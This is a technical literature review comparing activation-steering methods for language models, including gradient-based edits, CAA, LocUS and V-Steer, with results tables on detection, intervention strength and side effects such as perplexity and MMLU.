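A detector usually needs labelled examples, and later layers may not use the direction it finds. An edit can instead follow the gradient of the model's own output, such as the logit of a chosen word. Recent comparisons mostly favour this gradient over detectors for changing the next word, but they contain much less evidence about longer text.

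### HDMI: changing the gap between two words

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, introduce HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention), which trains nothing before it edits. After "The key", a model prefers "is". To make it treat the subject as plural, HDMI raises the margin

m(h) = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

by moving the activation h along the gradient of m. It normally edits the last layer, at the position that predicts the verb. Each token there has a vector whose dot product with h gives its logit, so the gradient of m is the vector for "are" minus the vector for "is". HDMI can also use sets of words, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was".

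An edit chosen only to raise the wanted word's logit can raise a competing word's logit more. If the vector for "are" is (2, 1) and the vector for "is" is (3, 1), a step of length 1 along the vector for "are" raises its logit by 2.24 but raises the logit of "is" by 3.13, so the model prefers "is" even more strongly. A step along the difference, "are" minus "is", which is (−1, 0), lowers the logit of "are" by 2 and that of "is" by 3, shifting the margin by 1 toward "are".

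HDMI was compared with three methods that rely on trained probes. AlterRep moves an activation across the boundaries of linear probes. FGSM follows a probe's gradient in one step, and PGD does so in many. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, and each edit was meant to switch the subject between singular and plural.

The edits are scored using two separate probes that weren't used to make them. Completeness is the probability one probe assigns to the intended grammatical number after the edit. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the other probe's estimate of an unrelated property, the number of a nearby noun that isn't the subject. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

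| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| HDMI, raising the wanted word only | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

HDMI also matched or beat the other methods on most of the grammatical tests in CausalGym. It did worst on a test that involves a gap in the subject position, where its reliability on Llama was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM and 0.95 for PGD.

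Probes estimated these scores from the edited activation, not from the words the model went on to write. The edit was also made at the last layer, so it has much the same effect as adding fixed amounts to the next token's logits, which a user could do without touching the activations. HDMI may be a dependable way to change a verb, but using it at this layer can't show how the model's earlier computations use the subject's number.

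Changing one word can make an earlier word wrong. If a user changes "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset", the pronoun should change too, but the model writes the pronoun first. A lookahead version of HDMI adds up the margins for edits several tokens ahead and passes their gradient back to the current activation. To compute this gradient, the method feeds the model an average of all tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities, because a gradient can't pass through the choice of a single token.

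In this example the model wrote "we were". The method failed when the related words were further apart. For example, after a user changed "his" to "her", the model wrote "the boy with the red shirt took her own bag". Khorasani and colleagues attribute such failures to a gradient that fades with distance. They give examples of lookahead edits but no success rate.

### iLens: following one activation to the answer

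For an edit in a middle layer, the gradient has to pass back through the later layers, where the rest of the prompt also affects the output. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, isolate the contribution of a single activation before they take the gradient. Their editing method works as follows:

1. Choose the activation h at one layer and one token.
2. Block attention so that the text before this token can affect the answer only through h. Later tokens can still draw on h and on one another.
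3. Compute the log-odds S of a chosen word at the end of the prompt, and the gradient g of S with respect to h.
4. Move h to h' = h + (S* − S)·g / (‖g‖² + 0.0001), where S* is the wanted log-odds.
5. Put h' into the ordinary model, with all its attention connections restored, and let it continue.

To replace one word with another, the method first sets a target probability of 0.01 for the old word, then a target of 0.99 for the new one.

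The formula in step 4 is almost the same as the rule RAPTOR uses to reach a chosen probability, with g in place of the probe's weights. The rule is exact for a linear probe, but here it relies on a first-order approximation. If S is −5 and the target probability is 0.99, or log-odds of about 4.6, the step has length 4.8 when g has length 2, and 48 when g has length 0.2. The method therefore takes its longest steps where g is smallest, although the approximation is least reliable over long steps.

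The researchers tested the edit on four kinds of text task. In the first, the model chooses a sport without stating it and then names it, and the researchers try to replace soccer with rugby. In the second, answering a question requires an unstated intermediate fact, such as which planet is fourth from the Sun, and the edit replaces that fact. The third tests whether replacing one concept with another, such as France with China, carries over to several questions. The fourth tests whether the model can name a concept that the researchers have inserted.

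The score averages the rise in the new word's probability and the fall in the old word's, over edits at each layer in turn. The method scored 19.2 to 23.6 percentage points on four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and 6.1 on Gemma 3 12B. The best competing method scored 5.7 to 7.6 on those four models and 3.3 on Gemma.

Two of the three competing methods used the same update but took the gradient through a simpler substitute for the later layers. One applied the model's final conversion to logits directly to the middle-layer activation. The other used J-Lens, which replaces all the later layers with a single matrix averaged over reference texts. The results are good evidence that a gradient should pass through the model's real later layers. Measuring the word's log-odds where the answer begins also worked better on all four tasks than measuring them at the edited token.

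Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't compare their edit with a trained probe or with CAA, so we can't tell from their results whether it beats a detector. Their scores also depend only on the old and new words, so damage to the rest of the text would not lower them.

### A fixed vector from rewarded actions

HDMI and iLens compute a new direction for every input. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) instead averages gradients into one fixed vector, which makes the method easier to compare with CAA. The paper tests it on game-playing networks, not language models.

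A network of this kind assigns a probability π(a) to each possible action a. The researchers record some games, score them for the behaviour that they want, and compute

v = average of (G − b)·∇log π(a)

over the actions in those games. Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to an activation, G is the reward that follows the action, and b is the reward expected at that point. An action that leads to more reward than expected contributes a push towards itself, and one that leads to less contributes a push away. For games that another network played, an extra weight corrects for how likely each action was. The edit adds a multiple of v to the activation on every move.

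The simplest test used a small grid with an upper and a lower route to a goal. The unedited network gave the upper route a probability of 43%, and the researchers tried to steer it toward each route.

| Edit | Probability of upper route when wanted (%) | Probability of lower route when wanted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 57 |
| CAA | 41 | 52 |
| K-Steering | 45 | 56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 82 | 83 |
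| Fine-tuning | 86 | 92 |

The vector worked just as well when the researchers built it from only one example of each route. According to Poupart and colleagues, CAA fails because the network receives the same input at the fork whichever route it is about to take, so its activation h is the same and the contrast is h − h = 0. CAA can find a difference only on the squares after the choice. That difference reflects a result of the choice, so adding it at the fork might not change the decision. The gradients of the two actions' log-probabilities do differ at the fork, and Policy Gradient Steering can use that difference.

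The method also did well in chess. The researchers built one vector for each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. For a network that imitates mid-level players, the vectors raised the log-probability of the right move by an average of 0.403, compared with 0.382 for fine-tuning. The vectors contained 1,152 numbers in total, while fine-tuning changed 663,552. Using all three vectors together gave a gain of 0.804, compared with 0.807 for fine-tuning.

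Results in simulated football were mixed. An edit meant to encourage passing raised one team's completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match. Another edit with the same aim, built from a second team's own matches, cut that team's completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2. A gradient that describes the effect of single actions may not be a reliable guide to behaviour that depends on eleven players over a whole match.

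### Three signals and two ways to combine them

Before a language model writes "he" or "she", its activation doesn't depend on which of the two comes next. Drechsel and Herbold compare methods that get their information from different sources, including CAA, which needs the word to be present, and gradient methods, which don't.

They start from sentences with a known next word and an alternative. After a passage about a man called Carl, for example, the right pronoun is "he" and the alternative is "she". They measure three signals for each word:

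- the activation values at the word itself, once it is part of the text;
- the activation gradient, which is the gradient of the word's loss with respect to the activation just before it;
- the weight gradient, which is the gradient of the same loss with respect to the model's weights.

The loss of a word y after the text x is −log P(y|x), so it is low when the model expects the word.

The researchers turn each signal into a direction in two ways. The simpler way subtracts the signal for one word from the signal for the other and averages the differences over examples. When the signal is activation values, this is CAA. The other way trains GRADIEND's small encoder and decoder to predict the difference from a single number. Applying both ways to the three signals gives six methods: CAA, GRADIEND and four new ones.

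**The sign matters.** A difference of activation values, "she" minus "he", points towards "she". A difference of loss gradients points the other way, because a gradient shows how to make the loss rise. Adding

D = ∇loss("she") − ∇loss("he")

would make "she" less likely. An edit towards "she" has to add a multiple of −D. Drechsel and Herbold write every edit as adding a direction that points towards the target, so for the gradient methods this direction has to include the minus sign.

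Writing out the losses shows how closely the method is related to HDMI:

−D = ∇[log P("she") − log P("he")] = ∇[logit of "she" − logit of "he"]

This is the gradient of HDMI's margin, so for activation gradients, the averaged direction is the mean of HDMI's gradient at a chosen layer over many examples. Davaripour's shutdown system did nearly the same thing when it averaged the gradient of the KEEP logit minus the STOP logit.

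### The models, tasks and scores

The comparison covers ten models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen-3.5 with 9 billion. The 15 tasks include four on meaning (gender, emotion, race and religion), three on facts about cities, two on pronouns, one on the language of a text, and five on simple procedures such as copying the value that belongs to a key. The researchers use sparse autoencoders as a reference, picking the existing feature that best separates the examples for each concept.

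Each method gets one score for detection and another for intervention. The detection score is the lowest of up to four figures. Two measure how often the detector ranks a random example of the concept above a neutral example, and above an example of a rival concept such as the other gender. The other two are the shares of neutral and rival examples that it correctly rejects. A detector with figures of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 therefore scores 0.60.

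The **Intervention** score is the average of two changes in the target word's probability. Suppose an edit towards "she" raises the probability of "she" from 0.20 to 0.60 where the model predicted "he", and the opposite edit lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50 where "she" was correct. The score is then (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30.

A very strong edit could raise the model's probability for one word while making its other predictions much worse. The researchers therefore compute 1 / (1 + average loss) on held-out validation text and reject any edit strength that lowers this figure by more than 1%. If the unedited model's average loss is 3.00 per token, the figure is 0.25 and the edited model's loss can be at most about 3.04. They try 31 strengths, from 0.00001 to 100,000, and keep the one with the largest effect within this limit.

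### Good detectors and good edits

Across the ten models, CAA, which uses activation values, was the best detector, but averaged weight gradients steered best. Averaged activation gradients steered about twice as well as CAA, and the autoencoder features had the lowest average intervention score.

Drechsel and Herbold also report all the scores for a smaller set of five models and eight tasks, where they added a logistic probe and other methods. The intervention scores in this set, multiplied by 100, average about 5.5 for CAA, 12.5 for averaged activation gradients and 14 for averaged weight gradients. The table shows one of the five models, Qwen-3.5-2B. The first two columns of scores are averages over the eight tasks.

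| Method | Detection | Intervention | Intervention: language of the text | Intervention: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 98.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| CAA | 95.9 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Activation values with encoder and decoder | 91.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Averaged activation gradients | 87.0 | 16.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Activation gradients with encoder and decoder | 90.1 | 13.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
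| Averaged weight gradients | 93.4 | 17.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| GRADIEND | 77.5 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Autoencoder feature | 83.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The difference is clearest when the model has to complete "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to". The right answer is "Maria", the indirect object. On this task the logistic probe scores 100.0 for detection but only 0.5 for intervention, so its direction separates the two names perfectly but barely changes which name the model writes. Averaged weight gradients score 99.5 for detection and 49.0 for intervention.

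Gradients don't make the better edit on every task. On Mistral 7B, the probe's direction scored 43.0 for changing the country that the model gives for a city, compared with 33.3 for averaged activation gradients and 16.0 for averaged weight gradients. CAA also beat both gradient methods at changing gender on that model. A detector's direction can steer well, but its detection score is poor evidence that it will.

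The encoder and decoder were rarely worth the extra training. With gradients, they usually made detection worse without improving intervention. They did improve intervention with activation values, but detection still got worse. Averaging also took less computing time than using the encoder and decoder.

Every method had trouble changing a text's language or emotion, the two hardest tasks overall. On Qwen-3.5-2B, none scored above 1.4 for language or 3.4 for emotion. A few results on other models were better, such as GRADIEND's 10.7 for emotion on Pythia. CAA still detected language almost perfectly on Qwen, scoring 98.3, so the activations did contain information about language.

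The design of the language task may explain part of the failure. The researchers hide an ordinary word, such as "book" in "he quietly reads about a famous book in the paper", and use its translation as the alternative. A model would rarely predict that particular word in either language. Suppose its probability is 0.5%. Even if one edit doubled this and the opposite edit cut it to zero, the score would be only 0.5 out of 100. An edit might change the language of a longer text more than these figures suggest, but the test doesn't measure that.

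**The score also favors gradients.** It measures the probability of the next word, and the gradient is by definition the direction that changes that probability fastest. A good score still isn't guaranteed, because one averaged direction has to work on new sentences and at strengths where the first-order approximation may fail. But a good score is weak evidence that the edit changes a concept rather than a few words. An edit that made "she" more likely everywhere could score well without changing anything else in how the model describes a person. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that they don't measure effects on longer texts.

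### The advantage depends on the layer

The averaged activation gradients doubled CAA's score only when the researchers selected a layer. For the averaging methods, they tested each layer alone and all layers together, then kept whichever detected the concept best on validation examples. They kept a single layer 93% of the time. The table shows how many points out of 100 the best single layer gained or lost compared with all layers together.

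| Method | Change in detection | Change in intervention |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | +9.5 | −2.8 |
| Averaged activation gradients | +20.7 | +7.2 |
| Averaged weight gradients | +14.3 | +1.3 |

Using one layer made CAA a better detector but a weaker edit, and it made activation gradients better at both detection and editing. When every method used all layers, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over CAA, while weight gradients still gave the strongest interventions.

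The factor of two therefore applies to edits at layers that the researchers chose for detection. In Pythia and GPT-2, where they examined every layer separately, layers that were good for detection often weren't good for intervention. Comparing the methods at layers chosen for their effect on the output would be more useful to someone who wants to edit activations. Both methods might improve, and the gap between them could grow or shrink.

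### Before or after the word

CAA may steer less well simply because it measures activations in the wrong place. It takes its difference at positions where "he" or "she" is already in the text, but the edit has to act before the word appears. The gradient methods measure and act before the word. Poupart and colleagues found something similar at the fork in the grid.

Drechsel and Herbold couldn't test this with CAA because their paired examples share the same opening text, so the difference in activations before the word is zero. They used autoencoder features instead. An autoencoder learns its features without these pairs, so they could select a feature from activations either at the word or just before it.

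Selecting the feature before the word raised the average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. The gain was large on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and absent on Pythia, GPT-2 and Mistral. Detection got worse on all ten models. Using up to 128 features instead of one changed the intervention and detection scores only slightly.

Position therefore seems to explain part of the gradients' advantage, but the test is indirect. Autoencoder features may steer badly for other reasons, which measuring at a different position wouldn't fix. A more direct test would build the CAA vector from sentences with different openings, such as passages about men and about women, and measure the activations just before the pronoun. COMPASS already does something similar when it compares problems the model is about to get right with problems it is about to get wrong.

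### Combining the two signals

If activations are better for detection and gradients for intervention, a method could use both. Drechsel and Herbold tried this with HYBRIEND. Its encoder turns activations into a single number, and its decoder learns from weight gradients how to turn that number into a change to the weights.

Across the five models and eight tasks, the hybrid was generally better than the other methods that use an encoder and decoder, but it didn't consistently beat plain averages. On Qwen-3.5-2B it averaged 90.4 for detection and 13.5 for intervention. CAA was better at detection, and averaged weight gradients were better at both. When GPT-2 had to copy the value for a key, the hybrid scored 27.3 for intervention, well above the 10.5 for averaged weight gradients. But on the gender task with Gemma 2 2B, the hybrid scored only 15.5 for detection.

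These results don't show that combining the signals is a bad idea. The hybrid changes the signals but keeps the encoder and decoder, which usually did worse than averaging when the signal was a gradient. It also uses activations from all layers at once, although detection was usually better from a single layer. A simpler combination would use a CAA detector as the gate and an averaged gradient as the edit. Davaripour's system has this form, with a different detector, but it changed too few answers to show whether the combination works.

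### How the comparison differs from AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also scores methods separately for detection and steering. Wu and colleagues found that good detection doesn't necessarily predict good steering, and Drechsel and Herbold's results support this on more layers and with gradient methods. The two studies measure different things, so their scores aren't comparable.

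AxBench combines activations from the whole input, tests two fixed layers, and uses language models to generate its examples and judge the steered text. Drechsel and Herbold measure activations at a particular word, try every layer for the averaging methods, and use no language model as a judge, so their scores don't depend on a judge's biases. But their scores cover only one word, while AxBench's cover whole responses. An edit that makes the next word much more likely could therefore score badly on AxBench if the rest of the response became repetitive or didn't address the request.

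The newer comparison includes one method from AxBench, ReFT-r1. It learns a single direction for each concept by training it to make the model produce the target words, so it too relies on gradients of the model's output. Its intervention score averages about 12.5 over the five models and eight tasks, the same as for averaged activation gradients and slightly below averaged weight gradients. On Qwen-3.5-2B it had the strongest effect of any method on copying a key's value, at 45.2, but its average detection score was only 54.5. Drechsel and Herbold suggest that its training doesn't teach it to separate a concept from competing ones, which their detection score requires.

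## Do edits to a few components do less harm than blanket edits?

In the tests so far, edits to a few well-chosen components often preserve something that blanket edits damage. But they can damage something else instead, and editing random components sometimes works just as well. Narrowing an edit can also weaken it, as happened when Drechsel and Herbold applied CAA only to the layer where it detected best.

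### Noise, spread and compensation

The argument for confining an edit to a few components is that an estimated steering vector contains noise in every entry. Suppose researchers estimate the vector by comparing average activations over 500 examples with the concept and 500 without. If an entry has a standard deviation of 1 and no connection with the concept, its two averages will still differ by chance, with a squared difference of about 2/500, or 0.004. Over 100,000 entries, these squared differences add up to 400. If the concept shifts 5,000 of the entries by 0.2 each, the real squared differences add up to only 200, so about two thirds of the vector's squared length is noise. Confining the edit to those 5,000 entries keeps all of the signal and reduces the noise from 400 to 20.

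More examples would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't remove consistent differences unrelated to the concept. If the toxic examples are mostly about politics, the difference of means will also push the model away from politics.

However, a concept may be spread over many components, and editing all of them can then do less harm than editing a few. Suppose 16 heads carry equal shares of the concept and the edit needs a total push of 16. If the side effects in each head grow with the square of its push, pushing every head by 1 does 16 units of harm, while pushing a single head by 16 does 256.

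Later layers may also compensate for a local change. If an edit raises a score by 10 and later layers then lower it by 6, the edit must be 2.5 times as large to get the full increase, and the larger edit may itself do harm.

### LocUS: a few heads and a few directions

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, confine an edit twice, to a few attention heads and to a few directions within each head. Their method, LocUS, works as follows:

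1. Compare texts with and without the property, and list the 140 or so words whose frequencies differ most. For sentiment, these include "terrible" and "wonderful".
2. Look up each word's vector in the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits.
3. Rebuild each head's outputs as weighted sums of 50 of these vectors, using the same 50 for every text. The head's score is the share of its outputs' squared length that the sums reproduce.
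4. Keep the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average. This left 32 to 49 heads out of roughly 1,000.
5. Compute the difference of means for each of these heads, and keep only the part that lies along 20 directions linked to the listed words. The head's output has 128 dimensions.
6. Scale up the edit so that its total length matches that of a blanket edit, then try ten strengths.

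A probe tests whether the property can be detected from a head's output, while this score measures how strongly the head writes in the directions of words associated with the property. Tallini and colleagues found that many heads allowed accurate detection, but few wrote strongly in these directions. Even the highest-scoring head for sentiment in a DeepSeek model reached only 0.11, so most of its output had little to do with the listed words.

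The blanket edit in their comparison adds a difference of means at every layer. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that most reduced the unwanted behaviour without lowering the MMLU score by more than 1% of its value or more than doubling perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives the percentages of toxic and positive text and a judge's sycophancy score from 0 to 100, all of which the researchers aimed to lower.

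| | Behaviour: no edit | Behaviour: blanket | Behaviour: LocUS | Perplexity: no edit | Perplexity: blanket | Perplexity: LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek 7B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama 8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Positive text, Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
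| Positive text, DeepSeek 7B | 65.8 | 36.5 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Positive text, Llama 8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral 7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek 7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.4 |

LocUS had the stronger effect in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, sycophancy on Llama, no method made a real difference. Both edits kept MMLU within 0.6 points of the unedited model's score, which the limit largely required.

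LocUS had a clear advantage without added harm in only one of the nine rows. For toxicity on Mistral, it left a third as much toxic text as the blanket edit at the same perplexity, with slightly higher MMLU. In the other eight rows, its perplexity was higher, often by a lot. When the researchers increased the edit strength, the blanket edit damaged general knowledge first, while LocUS preserved knowledge but reduced fluency. LocUS therefore seems to do less harm to knowledge and more to fluency, and a stricter limit on perplexity could have changed the ranking.

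Editing only selected heads, without restricting the directions, was enough to beat the blanket edit in all nine cases. On Mistral, this cut toxicity to 0.3%, but MMLU fell from 62.0% to 61.2% and perplexity rose to 13.0. Restricting the directions as well avoided most of this damage, but that edit was applied at half the strength and left 2.0% of the text toxic.

The method also worked on a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where it edited about 3% of the heads. It reduced positive text to 0.9%, compared with 38.7% for the blanket edit, but again raised perplexity more (9.2 against 5.9). Tallini and colleagues note that LocUS applies only to properties that show up in word choice. They also didn't test randomly chosen heads, so it's unclear how much the choice of heads contributed.

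### Selected heads, random heads and the rest

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control. Editing selected heads had nearly the same effect on the target as editing all heads. The paper studies cases where a developer's system prompt conflicts with the user's request, such as when the system prompt asks for an answer in English and the user asks for French. The model should follow the system prompt, but unedited Llama 3.1 8B did so in only about 8% of cases.

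The V-Steer method first calculates how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the logit of the first token the model will write. Like COMPASS, it counts only the direct contribution. If the user's instruction contributes more through a head than the system instruction does, V-Steer edits that head. It multiplies the value vectors (what the head copies) by 3.5 for the system instruction and by 0.25 for the user's. If a head's contributions were 0.4 from the system and 1.2 from the user, they would become 1.4 and 0.3.

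Zeng and colleagues also tried gradient times activation, a score that takes more compute and includes effects through later layers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over their four test settings. The last column shows how often the reply collapsed into repetition.

| Heads edited | System instruction followed (%) | Collapsed replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by direct contribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
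| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| All | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| A random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| All except those selected | 9.8 | 0.38 |

These results fit the argument about noise well. The heads that the direct score left out contributed almost nothing to the target, yet editing them caused the most collapses. Editing all heads was about one point more effective than editing the selected ones, but replies collapsed 14 times as often. Collapses were still rare in every case, affecting fewer than four replies in a thousand.

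The two selection methods gave almost the same results, so indirect effects seem to matter little for choosing heads here. This is reassuring for COMPASS too, although evidence from one model and one kind of task is not conclusive.

Selecting heads didn't prevent all side effects, and their size depended heavily on what the edit suppressed and how strongly. A simpler version of V-Steer treats the whole system message and the whole user message as the conflicting instructions, so on an ordinary exam question it suppresses the question itself. This version lowered the MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. Multiplying the user's value vectors by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the drop to 1.9 points, but in one setting the model then followed the system instruction in only 60.6% of cases, compared with 82.9% at 0.25.

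### When no choice of heads helps

Limiting an edit to a few components can't make an ineffective direction work. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a puzzle where it must reach a target by combining six numbers with arithmetic. The model writes out every step and writes BACK when it abandons a path. After each step, the researchers can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable.

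Linear detectors could predict whether an attempt would succeed, and by the end of a solution they ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers then tried to improve the model's answers with three kinds of vector: probe weights, CAA vectors, and vectors trained by gradient descent to make correct answers more likely.

None of the edits helped reliably, however many heads the researchers edited. The unedited model solves about 71% of puzzles, leaving roughly 74 of 256 to fix. The best CAA edit fixed five wrong answers but broke four right ones, and the best trained vector fixed five and broke three. Adding probe directions to all 22 heads fixed three and broke seven. In a separate test on 512 puzzles, editing heads chosen for a large difference between right and wrong attempts did no better overall than editing random heads.

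These tests could have missed a gain of one or two percentage points, and a tiny model trained on one puzzle may not resemble a large language model. The ChainSearch model already writes out its working, so it could not have made the kind of gain that COMPASS seems to have made.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In an early test on facts, edits did not work best where researchers had found the information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned. They used causal tracing to find where the model stored each fact. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the answer's probability, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of that probability returned.

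They also changed each fact with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

The 94.7% may partly reflect poor results at the last layer, since ROME scored above 96% at every other layer. But Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

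A later study suggests that the choice of site matters more for crude edits than for trained ones. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated ITI on Alpaca 7B, editing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. When the edit was the usual difference of means, these heads clearly beat 16 sets of random heads. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set, using pairs of true and false answers. With these trained edits, random heads often did as well as the probe-selected heads, and both did about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer.

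They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these could each make the model about as truthful as the full training did, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The probe-selected heads were still slightly better on multiple-choice questions. As in the tests of LoFiT and those by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the choice of heads mattered less once the edits were trained.

An edit confined to a few components may generalise differently from an unrestricted one, even when it can achieve its target. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied small agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when there is only one. In five model families, they found a layer where changing the activation along one direction turned 72% to 100% of these questions into correct actions. Random directions changed at most one case in 74.

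Zavattari and colleagues then fine-tuned the weights, either only in the layers around that site or without that restriction, using the same data and training recipe. The restricted version did better on Qwen2.5 3B, where the unrestricted version failed a test of whether the model kept useful behaviour, such as asking for clarification when a request really is ambiguous. The unrestricted version did better on three other model families, and the result on Phi-4 varied between runs. They twice wrote down a rule to predict which version would do better, and both rules failed on new models.

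### The same location, but different resistance

Compensation and redundancy may explain why similar sites respond so differently. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied a common math mistake in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything after it right. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, most of these signs were decided in the last quarter of the layers.

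The researchers subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream in each model. This corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in calculus problems on Llama 3.3 70B but almost none on Phi-4, although the sign was decided just as late in both models. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the same sign, and its logit was typically almost 18 above that of the alternative. An edit that counters a few of these layers leaves the others' contributions to the original sign in place.

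In Qwen2.5 72B, layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus whether or not it is right, while layer 77 pushes towards a plus, most strongly when the model then writes a plus. Late layers can therefore oppose each other, but this does not show that layer 77 would respond to an edit made earlier in the model. Agarwal and colleagues compare Phi-4's redundancy to the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues studied, in which later layers partly make up for a removed component.

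At the strength that corrected wrong minus signs, even a well-placed edit also broke answers in which the minus was right. On Llama the edit left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, but on Mistral it damaged correct answers with either sign. Even when it changes only a few components, the edit needs a gate that detects when the minus is wrong.

The response to a small trial edit may predict whether steering will succeed better than the location of a representation does. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found, on 3,000 examples, that measures of where a model represents something added little to predictions of how steering would turn out, while the response to a weak edit was much more informative. A gradient estimates the response to a very weak edit, so this finding gives some support to choosing sites by gradient instead of by detector accuracy.

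### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test should compare the side effects of edits that have the same effect on the target. On Llama 8B, LocUS reached 2.0% toxicity with a perplexity of 14.3, and the blanket edit reached 2.8% with a perplexity of 11.2. These results don't show which edit would do less harm at equal toxicity. The researchers could adjust the strength of each edit until toxicity matches, then compare fluency and general ability. They could also match the side effects and compare the effects on the target, as Sun and colleagues did when they compared Steer2Edit with other methods at equal performance on unrelated tasks.

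Two edits with the same α can differ in size. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) used a decision-tree classifier to select the entries of each activation that best distinguish positive from negative words. Editing only these entries could change the sentiment, while editing every entry produced gibberish. But on Qwen3 4B, the full vector had a length of up to about 1,150, and the selected entries had a length of less than 50, so a full edit at α = 0.2 could be more than four times as long as a selected one at α = 1. The gibberish may be due more to the length of the edit than to the number of entries edited.

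**Equal tuning** matters because a baseline can lose just because its settings were poorly chosen. When Tallini and colleagues steered the 67-billion-parameter model away from sycophancy, the blanket edit did best at the highest strength they tried. At that strength, MMLU was unchanged and perplexity had risen only from 5.8 to 6.0, so a stronger blanket edit might have closed the gap with LocUS (58.2 against 54.4). Searching for the best heads or layers is also tuning, so the blanket edit should get a comparable number of trials.

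Editing random sites as a comparison tests whether the selection itself helps. The random sites should match the selected ones in number, depth and total size of the edit, and their edit strength should be tuned separately. Laurent and colleagues matched the number of steering vector entries and the layers. When Gemma 3 4B wrote in Hausa, the selected entries produced the intended sentiment in 66% of texts and random entries in 17%. But the random entries may be smaller than the selected ones, so the total size of the edit may not have been equal.

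Editing randomly chosen heads as a control helps separate the benefit of editing fewer components from that of editing the right ones. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, editing a random half of the heads caused slightly more collapses than editing all of them. The advantage therefore came from choosing the heads well, since making fewer edits did not by itself make the model safer to steer.

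## How reliably do the edits change only what they should?

Most of the tests so far checked for side effects with general measures such as MMLU and perplexity. An edit can pass these tests and still change something closely related to its target. For example, an edit that makes a model treat the subject of a sentence as plural may also make it treat a nearby noun as plural.

### Completeness and selectivity

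*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced the completeness, selectivity and reliability scores that Khorasani and colleagues later used for HDMI.

For an edit that switches a property, completeness is simply the probability that a separate validation probe gives to the intended value. Some methods try to remove a property instead, so the ideal probe output is 50% for each value. In that case

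completeness = 1 − 2·|p − 0.5|

where p is the probability of either value. For the property that the edit should leave alone,

selectivity = 1 − |change in p| ÷ (largest possible change)

If the probe's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that is half of the largest possible change, so selectivity is 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0. An ordinary average would give it about 0.5.

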